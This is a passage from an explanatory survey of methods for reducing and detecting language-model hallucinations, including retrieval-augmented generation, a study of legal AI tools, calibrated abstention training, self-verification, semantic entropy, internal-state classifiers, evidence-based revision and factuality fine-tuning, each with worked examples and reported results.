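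*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) examines how context-aware decoding affects questions that a model already answers correctly without a document. The models tested included Llama and Ministral models. In one example, a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. It answered "Michael Gambon" both from memory and with a passage that confirmed it, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor.

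The formula explains how this can happen. Suppose the model gives "Michael" 98% and "Richard" 0.1% without the passage. The passage mentions the first actor, which might shift the figures to 90% and 5%. With α = 1, "Michael" scores 0.83 and "Richard" 2.5. When the right token is already almost certain, its probability can barely rise, so the contrast can favour a wrong token whose probability rises more. DoLa's rule of excluding tokens below a tenth of the top probability would have prevented the error in this case.

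Tao and Agrawal instead propose switching between predictions made with and without the document. If the two nearly agree and the model is confident without the document, the program ignores the document for that token. Otherwise it uses the document as usual, and applies a contrast only when the prediction with the document is uncertain. They found that the contrast was rarely needed, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from deciding when to use the document.

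The researchers could not test any of these decoders on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's service did not provide the token scores. Steering needs even more access, since it changes values inside the network. The evidence on newer models therefore comes from fairly small models with downloadable weights, and only the companies that run the largest models can test these methods on those models.

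### Facts the model never learned

All these methods use only information already in the model or the prompt. Suppose a user asks for the first name of a councillor called Smith, and neither the training data nor the prompt contains it. The name could be John or James. The training data would be the same in both cases, so the trained model and the output of any decoding rule or steering vector would be the same too. If a method makes the model answer "John" 70% of the time, it can answer "James" at most 30% of the time. A different method can change these percentages, but it cannot make the model reliable in both cases.

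The details of each method fit this argument. Factual-nucleus sampling only removes tokens from the set the model can sample. DoLa can promote a token only if the last layer already gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token. Inference-time intervention adds the same numbers whether the question is about a councillor or a vaccine, so they cannot contain the answer to either. They can make "I have no comment" more likely, which avoids a false answer but does not provide the correct one.

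These methods can help when the model has learned a fact but ranks a more familiar answer above it. For example, LLaMA-33B dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to 4 July 1776 with ordinary decoding and to 2 August, the correct date, with DoLa. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct falsehoods that the model learned in training.

Context-aware decoding can produce a fact that is new to the model, such as Argentina's third World Cup, but only if the document contains it. The method cannot distinguish a correct document from a mistaken one. Huang points out that if a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token whose probability depends most on the passage, and the contrast will then favour it.

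## Giving the model documents to write from

A model can state a fact it never learned in training if its prompt includes a document containing that fact. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates the search for the document. A retriever picks passages from a large collection, and a generator writes an answer from the question and the passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) and trained the two parts as one system. The first author is Patrick Lewis, and Mike Lewis, who worked on the story planner, is a co-author.

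### How the retriever and the generator work together

Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One network turns each passage into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the question. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the passage's score. The program keeps the highest-scoring passages, usually five or ten, and converts their scores into probabilities p(z|x), where x is the question and z a passage. The generator, a 400-million-parameter model called BART, then computes p(y|x, z), the probability of an answer y given the question and that passage. The probability of the answer is the sum over the passages:

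P(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Suppose a user asks when US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the retriever finds two passages:

| Passage | p(z\|x) | Probability of "2019" | Probability of "2014" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, about the approval | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| B, about the outbreak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

"2019" gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and "2014" gets 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.245. If the retriever had preferred passage B by 0.7 to 0.3, "2019" would get 0.41 and "2014" 0.505. The system would give the wrong year, even though it had found the right passage and the generator had not changed.

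Training minimises −log P(y|x) on pairs of questions and answers, and nobody has to label the right passage at this stage. If passage A makes the correct answer more probable than passage B does, raising p(A|x) lowers the loss, so the retriever learns to favour passages that help. The formula has the same form as the 2019 story planner's, with a passage in place of a plan. This similarity does not show that the planner led to the retrieval method, since Lewis and colleagues cite three other papers by Angela Fan but not that one.

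The formula above is for RAG-Sequence, which assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole answer. RAG-Token computes the sum separately for each token, which lets an answer combine facts from several passages but makes it easier to mix them up. Suppose a user asks about "Smith", and the retriever gives equal weight to a passage about John Smith, a chemist, and one about James Smith, a painter. With either passage, the generator gives the first name and the profession in that passage a probability of 90% each, and those in the other passage 5% each. RAG-Sequence then gives "John, a chemist" a probability of 41% and "John, a painter" 4.5%, while RAG-Token gives both 23%.

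RAG-Sequence correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval, answered 34.5%. Lewis and colleagues also had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair from RAG-Token and the other from BART alone. The readers found RAG-Token's clue more factual in 43% of pairs and BART's in 7%.

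### Early evidence from conversation

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) tested whether retrieval also helps a chatbot. It used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of two-person conversations in which one speaker could look things up in Wikipedia. The test conversations were about topics that were not in the training data.

Researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 replies from each system. They saw the conversation, the human speaker's reply, the text that speaker had used, and the retrieved document that most resembled the system's reply. They judged whether the system's reply made sense, was engaging, and contained some correct knowledge, and whether any of it was false. All the systems in the table use BART as the generator. FiD-RAG uses the retriever from RAG, but its generator draws on all the passages at once instead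 of averaging separate predictions.

| System | Passages | Some false content | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | – | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART on its own generated a reply that gave his birth year as 1931 and included a claim that he had played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token's reply gave the correct year, 1977, and described him as French.

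The raters were colleagues of the people who built the systems. Samples of 100 leave a margin of error of up to about nine points, much smaller than the fall from 68% to 22% or less. The gap between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token fits the Smith example, but it could be chance. FiD-RAG's replies were false more than twice as often when it used more passages, and Shuster and colleagues concluded that adding documents can do harm. They attribute the slight loss of engagement to replies that stay too close to the retrieved text.

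### The test of legal research tools

Companies soon marketed retrieval to lawyers as a way to eliminate nearly all hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims by putting the same questions to three products and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without retrieval. Two of the products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search cases and statutes. The third, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, searches only guides written by the company's lawyers.

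They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test:

- 80 were general research questions, some of them from preparation material for the bar exam.
- 70 concerned law that varies between courts or has changed over time.
- 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels.
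- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion.

Graders with legal training read every response and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, a response that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader, who had not seen the first marks, re-marked 48 responses and agreed on 85% of them.

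| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, incomplete responses left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three. But when Magesh and colleagues compared only direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI has a low overall hallucination rate because it often gives no complete answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error.

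The companies' promises partly depended on a narrow meaning of "hallucination". When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*. The case exists and the link works, so the citation is "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense, but a different judge wrote the opinion. The retriever probably chose the case because its plaintiff is William Luther and the text often mentions a judge.

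Critics objected that the first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI only with Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters does not intend for researching cases and statutes. According to LawNext (2024), Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. The complaint was reasonable, but when the company then granted access, the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other two. LexisNexis (2024) quoted favourable parts of the study in its publicity.

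Both companies also reported better results from their own tests. A LexisNexis executive told LawNext that the company had found a much lower rate and that the researchers used a wider definition of hallucination. Dahn, who runs Westlaw's product management, prefers the term "errors" in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), because many people take a hallucination to be a fabrication. The wider definition raises the count, but it covers mistakes that matter to lawyers, who may rely on a real case that decided the opposite of what they were told.

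Thomson Reuters said that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate on questions customers actually ask, and that the study included kinds of question the company rarely or never sees. Magesh and colleagues concede that they chose hard questions and that their error rates are not estimates for everyday use. However, the tools did best on the false-premise questions, so those questions did not inflate the error rates, and errors also occurred on ordinary research questions. The 90% figure is hard to assess because the company published neither the questions nor the graded answers.

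The results are also old, as Magesh and colleagues ran the tests between March and May 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying them to LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. The article also reports that a US appeals court found false quotations from real cases in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, which shows that such errors still occur but not how often. In HalluHard's 2026 results, about a third of legal claims failed even with web search. However, HalluHard tested general-purpose models and counted claims rather than whole responses, so its results do not show whether legal tools have improved since 2024.

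### Where retrieval goes wrong

The three legal tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could look for the cause of each hallucination. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated responses that each cause contributed to. Some responses had several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
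| Source that does not apply, for instance from the wrong court or overruled | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Retrieval sometimes finds nothing relevant, which contributed to almost half of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording. Finding the right source can also require legal reasoning. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guides to dismissal in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence. A generator can still answer from memory when retrieval fails, but it is usually wrong. In Lewis and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, RAG was right in only 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved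 passage contained the answer.

**A wrong or outdated source.** Inapplicable sources contributed to between 23% and 38% of the legal tools' hallucinations. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited the case that overturned it as support. Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of outdated sources by asking RAG who held 82 positions, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, RAG named 68% of the 2018 holders correctly, but with the 2016 copy it named only 4%. The experiment also shows an advantage of retrieval, since replacing the collection updates the answers without retraining.

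An answer can be faithful to its source and still be outdated. FiD-RAG described Thierry Henry as the current manager of the football club Monaco. That was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made, but not when they checked the reply.

A model can ignore the retrieved passage and rely on its memory, because nothing in the RAG formula forces p(y|x, z) to depend much on the passage. Lewis and colleagues found that once RAG had begun the title of a Hemingway novel, it no longer depended on any particular passage to finish it, because the title was already stored in BART's parameters. This is harmless when the memory is right, but when the memory conflicts with the document, the model may still follow its memory. In the swapped-name test of context-aware decoding, LLaMA-30B with ordinary decoding followed the document for only 9.6% of questions.

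That test dates from 2023, but the legal study includes a case that looks similar. In it, Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts judge abortion laws by the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss the change, and the title of one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. Decades of older text about the standard may have influenced the answer more than the articles did, although outsiders cannot see which parts of the articles the model received.

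**Some citations do not support their sentences.** The retriever may have found the right document, but the generator misreports it. On HalluHard's research questions, models with web search made this mistake at least four times as often as they gave a faulty reference. Faulty reasoning of this kind contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. In one answer, the tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner that it would recognise this property. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader who follows the link finds a real case and has to study it to notice the mistake.

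### Training confidence in answers from retrieved text

A system that cannot always find or use the right passage should at least abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, train models to do this by reinforcement learning. They gave each question the same five Wikipedia passages throughout and had the model generate a group of responses, each of them either an answer or "I don't know". The model's confidence c in an answer is the average probability of its tokens. The rewards for answers are

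right: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²

wrong: −1 − 0.5 × c²

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 therefore scores about −1.41, and one with a confidence of 0.4 scores −1.08. The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out:

abstention: 0.5 × (2q − 1)

Here q is the estimated probability that the model would answer this question correctly less than half the time. If one of the five attempted answers in the group is right, q is 0.89 and the reward for abstaining is 0.39. If four are right, the reward for abstaining is −0.39. A right answer always gets at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most −1, so the reward for abstaining always falls between the two.

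Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two fairly small models and three sets of questions. The table shows the average results for Llama 3 8B, calculated from their published scores. TruthRL is an earlier method with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows abstention | 33% | 31% | 36% |
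| Reward for right answers only | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 42% | 20% | 37% |
| CalibraRL | 36% | 14% | 50% |

CalibraRL more than halved the wrong answers compared with prompting alone, and 69% of the answers it attempted were right, up from 50%. However, it abstained on a large number of questions. The model that was rewarded only for right answers got 54% of the questions right with the same passages, so CalibraRL must often abstain on questions that could have been answered correctly. On Llama, TruthRL and CalibraRL do equally well if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and CalibraRL is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL.

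Calibration also improved. Zhang and colleagues measured the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. Across both models and all three sets of questions, the gap shrank by 30.8%, from 35 to 24 percentage points. Removing either the confidence penalty or the adjustable reward for abstention lowered accuracy on attempted questions by only one or two points.

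The method trains the generator but not the retriever. It can teach a model to abstain when the passages do not seem to contain an answer. But an outdated passage may state its answer as clearly as a current one, and the model is then likely to assign that answer high token probabilities and unlikely to abstain.

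## Checking a draft for unsupported claims

A developer can also let the model write freely and check the draft afterwards. Some checks use only the model, by asking it further questions, sampling more answers or reading values inside the network. Others compare the draft with documents from a search engine. Checks without documents can still catch errors, because a model may get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about it directly.

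### Asking the model about its own draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own work in four steps. Their example is a request to name politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts an answer. The list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. From the request and the draft, the model generates checking questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
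3. The model answers the questions without the draft in its prompt. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model revises the draft to fit these answers. Trump stays on the list, and Clinton and Bloomberg drop out.

The third step works better when the model can't see the draft, because each token it generates depends on the text before it. If the prompt lists Clinton among people born in New York, "New York" becomes a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared versions that showed the draft with versions that hid it, using LLaMA-65B. The first two columns of results give the share of listed items that were correct. The third gives the FActScore of generated biographies, which is the share of their claims that Wikipedia supports.

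| Version | People by birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Draft visible | 29% | 15% | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Draft hidden, each question answered alone | 32% | 22% | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus a separate comparison of each answer with the draft | – | – | 71.4% | 12.3 |

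Hiding the draft helped on every task. Answering each question in its own prompt also keeps one answer from influencing the next, but the results do not show a clear benefit. The model answered about 70% of the individual birthplace questions correctly, but only about 17% of the names in the original birthplace lists were correct. Naming people from a city is harder than recalling where a given person was born, so the model can often reject a name it listed wrongly.

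Checking also removes correct content. On the birthplace lists, the best version removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones. The biographies lost much less correct content. Multiplying the scores by the number of claims gives roughly 9.3 supported claims per biography before checking and 8.8 after, while unsupported claims fell from 7.3 to 3.5.

Yes-or-no questions, such as whether Clinton was born in New York, led to lower accuracy on the Wikipedia categories than open questions did (19% versus 22%). In examples from ChatGPT, the answers tended to confirm the suggested fact whether it was right or wrong.

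A model that has learned a falsehood will probably repeat it when asked directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification can confirm wrong answers in this way, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Perplexity, a chatbot with web search, scored 61.6% on the biographies, below the best checked version, but it did better on very rare facts. The evidence for newer models is also mixed. When Sun had Llama 3 criticise and revise its answers with the draft still visible, one judge's scores rose and another's fell.

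### Comparing repeated answers

Another way to check a text is to generate it again and look for differences. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) illustrate this in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has learned about Messi will almost always continue with "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated samples will disagree. A claim that appears in only one sample is therefore more likely to be made up.

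SelfCheckGPT tested its method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages generated by GPT-3, mostly about people, with all 1,908 sentences labelled by hand. Only 27% of the sentences were accurate. For each passage, GPT-3 then generated 20 more from the same prompt. In the most accurate version of the method, ChatGPT judged whether each of these 20 passages supported each sentence in the original. A sentence's score is the share of passages that do not support it, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

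Manakul and colleagues ranked the sentences by this score and measured the average precision as they flagged more of them. The method scored 93.4 out of 100 for finding inaccurate sentences. The best ranking by GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5, and a random ranking would score 73.0 because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. Finding accurate sentences was harder. The method scored 67.1, compared with 27.0 for a random ranking, so it still confused many accurate sentences with inaccurate ones.

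The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking each one against 20 samples required generating 20 extra passages and making about 160 comparisons. Using four samples instead lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so a good reference text is a better check than agreement between samples.

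### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measure disagreement between meanings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their program samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then computes

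H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. (The main version of the method weights answers by their probabilities instead of counting them, but counting works about as well and needs only the text.)

Suppose a user asks when US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the ten answers are "2019" six times, "2014" three times and "2021" once. The entropy is

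−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If all ten gave 2019, it would be zero, however differently the model worded them. It would also be zero if all ten gave the wrong year, such as 2014. The method measures only whether the answers agree, so it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

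Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions: quiz questions, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real search queries, and school mathematics. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

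| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it several of its answers | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the network's internal values | 0.687 |

The test counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including consistent mistakes, which semantic entropy is not designed to find. The score therefore understates how well the method detects answers that change from sample to sample. Failing to detect consistent mistakes is still a serious limitation, and uncertainty-based detectors missed half of them in Kim and colleagues' tests.

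Grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Both answers were correct, but the program treated them as different in meaning and flagged them.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model generate questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

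### Reading the network's internal values

Sampling ten answers takes much longer than generating one. A classifier that uses the network's internal values needs only the original answer, but it has to be trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong. It may learn features of the training questions instead of signs of error, and fail on a new subject.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to remove the influence of the subject. Their method, QAOD, records a list of numbers from each layer of the network at the last token of the question, h_Q, and another at the last token of the answer, h_A. It then subtracts the part of the answer's list that points in the same direction as the question's:

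v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / |h_Q|²) × h_Q

For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, with h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 4). Then h_A · h_Q = 6 and |h_Q|² = 4, so the method subtracts (6/4) × (2, 0) = (3, 0) from h_A, which leaves v = (0, 4). It then selects the layers and positions where right and wrong answers differ most relative to their usual spread, and trains a small classifier on them.

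To see how QAOD handles an unfamiliar subject, Siyang Yao and colleagues (not the Yao of the story planner) trained it on general-knowledge questions and tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives the AUROC in percent. SINdex samples ten answers and groups them by meaning, much like semantic entropy, and does not need marked answers.

| Model | Best earlier classifier | QAOD | SINdex |
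|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.2 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.8 | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.5 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 66.1 | 77.5 | 81.4 |

QAOD beat the best earlier classifier by 11 to 19 points. Training the same version on biomedical questions raised its score by only about two points, so its score depends little on training in the same subject. A different version, which also uses the question's own values, beat or matched SINdex on subjects it was trained on. But QAOD scored below SINdex for all four models on biomedical questions when it had not been trained on them. QAOD's advantage is speed, at 0.013 seconds per question, about 2% of the time needed to generate the answer.

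Part of the signal may come from the question rather than the answer. On the biomedical questions, a classifier that used only the network's internal values for the question scored 71.1 for Qwen3 14B and 73.0 for Qwen3 30B, which suggests that it recognised questions the model tends to get wrong. Such a detector can warn users about a difficult question but cannot tell a right answer to it from a wrong one. Like activation steering, QAOD requires access to the network's internal values.

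### Revising a draft against evidence

A search engine can expose an error even if the model makes it every time. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built *RARR*, a system that researches a finished text and edits it. The language model PaLM first generates questions about everything in the text that needs checking, an approach for which they cite Narayan and colleagues' question-and-answer blueprints. For each question, the system searches Google, takes five pages and keeps the most relevant snippet. PaLM then judges whether the snippet and the text give the same answer, and edits the text only if they disagree. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.

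One text stated that an Indian pay commission submitted its report in 2016. RARR found a page that gave the date as 19 November 2015, and changed only the year. An older editing system, EFEC, cut the same text to one sentence about the year the commission was created. The table gives the share of sentences that people judged fully supported by the evidence, and the share of texts whose original intent survived completely.

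| Texts | Supported before | After RARR | Intent kept | After EFEC | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to search queries | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Replies in conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% |

RARR's edits kept the point of the text, but more than half the sentences still lacked full support. One reason is that the system usually keeps a claim when it finds no evidence for it. Some of these claims are obvious and need no source, but others are hallucinations.

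Irrelevant evidence can also introduce errors. A text correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, which shows reruns, and changed the network to MeTV. In another case, RARR corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five, which no longer follows.

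The wording of a search can also affect which evidence it finds. When Gao and colleagues searched for the claim that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that repeated it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article naming South Carolina.

*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless returned to searching for statements, because generated questions can be irrelevant or leave facts out. Its system, FIDES, splits each sentence into single facts, replaces pronouns with names and searches for every fact. FIDES beat earlier methods by an average of 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the model, on a 0-to-1 score that combines how much of the answer the evidence supports with how much of the evidence is useful. But this score rises whenever a page supports the sentence, even if both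 are wrong, so it would not reveal the problem with the peaches. Editing sometimes left the scores unchanged or lowered them, and Yan and colleagues suspect that missed errors and faulty edits were the cause.

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), a system from IBM, deals with the claims that RARR leaves in place. It links each atomic claim to the passages that support or contradict it and computes the probability that the claim is true. A model then uses the evidence to rewrite claims below 0.5, which count as false, and removes claims at exactly 0.5, which count as unverified. The cycle repeats until the share of supported claims reaches a target or stops rising. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that this improved accuracy more than rival methods did, but the same program finds the errors during correction and scores the results, so a claim that it wrongly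 accepts would pass both times.

### Costs, false alarms and missed errors

The table compares the work needed to check a text of eight sentences, with one checking question per sentence. The figures for semantic entropy are instead for a single short answer.

| Method | Extra work | Source of false alarms | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification, each question alone | 10 model calls, or 18 with separate comparisons | Wrong answers to checking questions | Errors the model repeats when asked directly |
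| SelfCheckGPT | 20 passages and 160 comparisons | True details that few samples mention | Errors that recur in most samples |
| Semantic entropy | 10 answers and 18 to 90 entailment checks | Answers that differ only in detail | Errors that recur in every sample |
| QAOD | No extra calls, but marked answers for training | Probably right answers to difficult questions | Probably wrong answers to questions that look easy |
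| RARR | 3 calls to generate questions, 8 searches, 8 checks and a call for each edit | Irrelevant or outdated pages | Claims without evidence, and errors that the pages share |

A detector's false alarm rate depends on the threshold a developer sets, so it can't be read from the AUROC alone. With an AUROC of 0.79, a detector might catch 70% of wrong answers while flagging 25% of right ones. If a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, that detector would flag 28 wrong answers and 15 right ones. If the model gets only five wrong, it would flag three or four wrong answers and about 24 right ones.

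For an accurate model, a flag is therefore a better reason to search for evidence than to delete the claim. Searching first takes time and money, but it can keep a true statement from being deleted. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that a revision based on a single search service inherits that service's gaps and biases. A sampling detector also will not trigger a search for an error that the model makes every time.

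## Training on rewards for accurate claims

Checking a draft adds work every time someone uses a model. Developers can instead run the checker during training and adjust the model to make answers with fewer false claims more likely. The trained model then answers without a search or a second draft.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this without human labels, which are expensive. They cite a cost of about $2,000 for fact-checking 505 biographies. Their method has four steps:

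1. A model generates several answers to each prompt, for instance ten short biographies of the same person.
2. FActScore computes the share of each answer's claims that Wikipedia supports.
3. A program compares every two answers to the same prompt and marks the one with the higher share as better. Ten biographies make 45 pairs.
4. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model to make the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

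With P for the probability of an answer under the model in training and P₀ for its probability before this stage, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

where σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Suppose one biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma makes 10 claims, 8 of them supported, and another makes 15 claims, 9 of them supported. The first is preferred because 80% of its claims are supported, compared with 60% for the second, even though the second has one more supported claim. At the start of training, P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the first biography and halves that of the second, the term in brackets rises to 1.39 and, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

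The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. The test covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data.

| Version | Biographies: right / wrong | Accuracy | Medical answers: right / wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Trained on example answers only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
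| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs scored by model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Compared with the chat version, the share of wrong claims fell by 58% on biographies, from 25.2% to 10.5%, and by 40% on medical questions. Each biography also contained about two fewer correct claims. Tian and colleagues tested activation steering on the same questions, and with it only 76% of claims were correct on biographies and 73% on medical questions.

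Because FActScore supplied both the training signal and the test results, people also checked answers from the older Llama 1. For biographies, human-rated accuracy rose by 26 points, about as much as FActScore. For medical answers, human-rated accuracy rose by 18 points and FActScore by 27, so FActScore overstated that gain.

The version in the last row of the table needs no reference text. Much like semantic entropy, it samples several answers to a question about each claim. It draws 20 answers and uses the share of the most common one as the score, so it also misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

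### Training on facts the model does not know

A more obvious way to make a model accurate is to fine-tune it on correct statements, which means continuing its training by maximum likelihood on a smaller set of examples. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model hallucinate more when the statements are new to it.

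They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from its earlier training.

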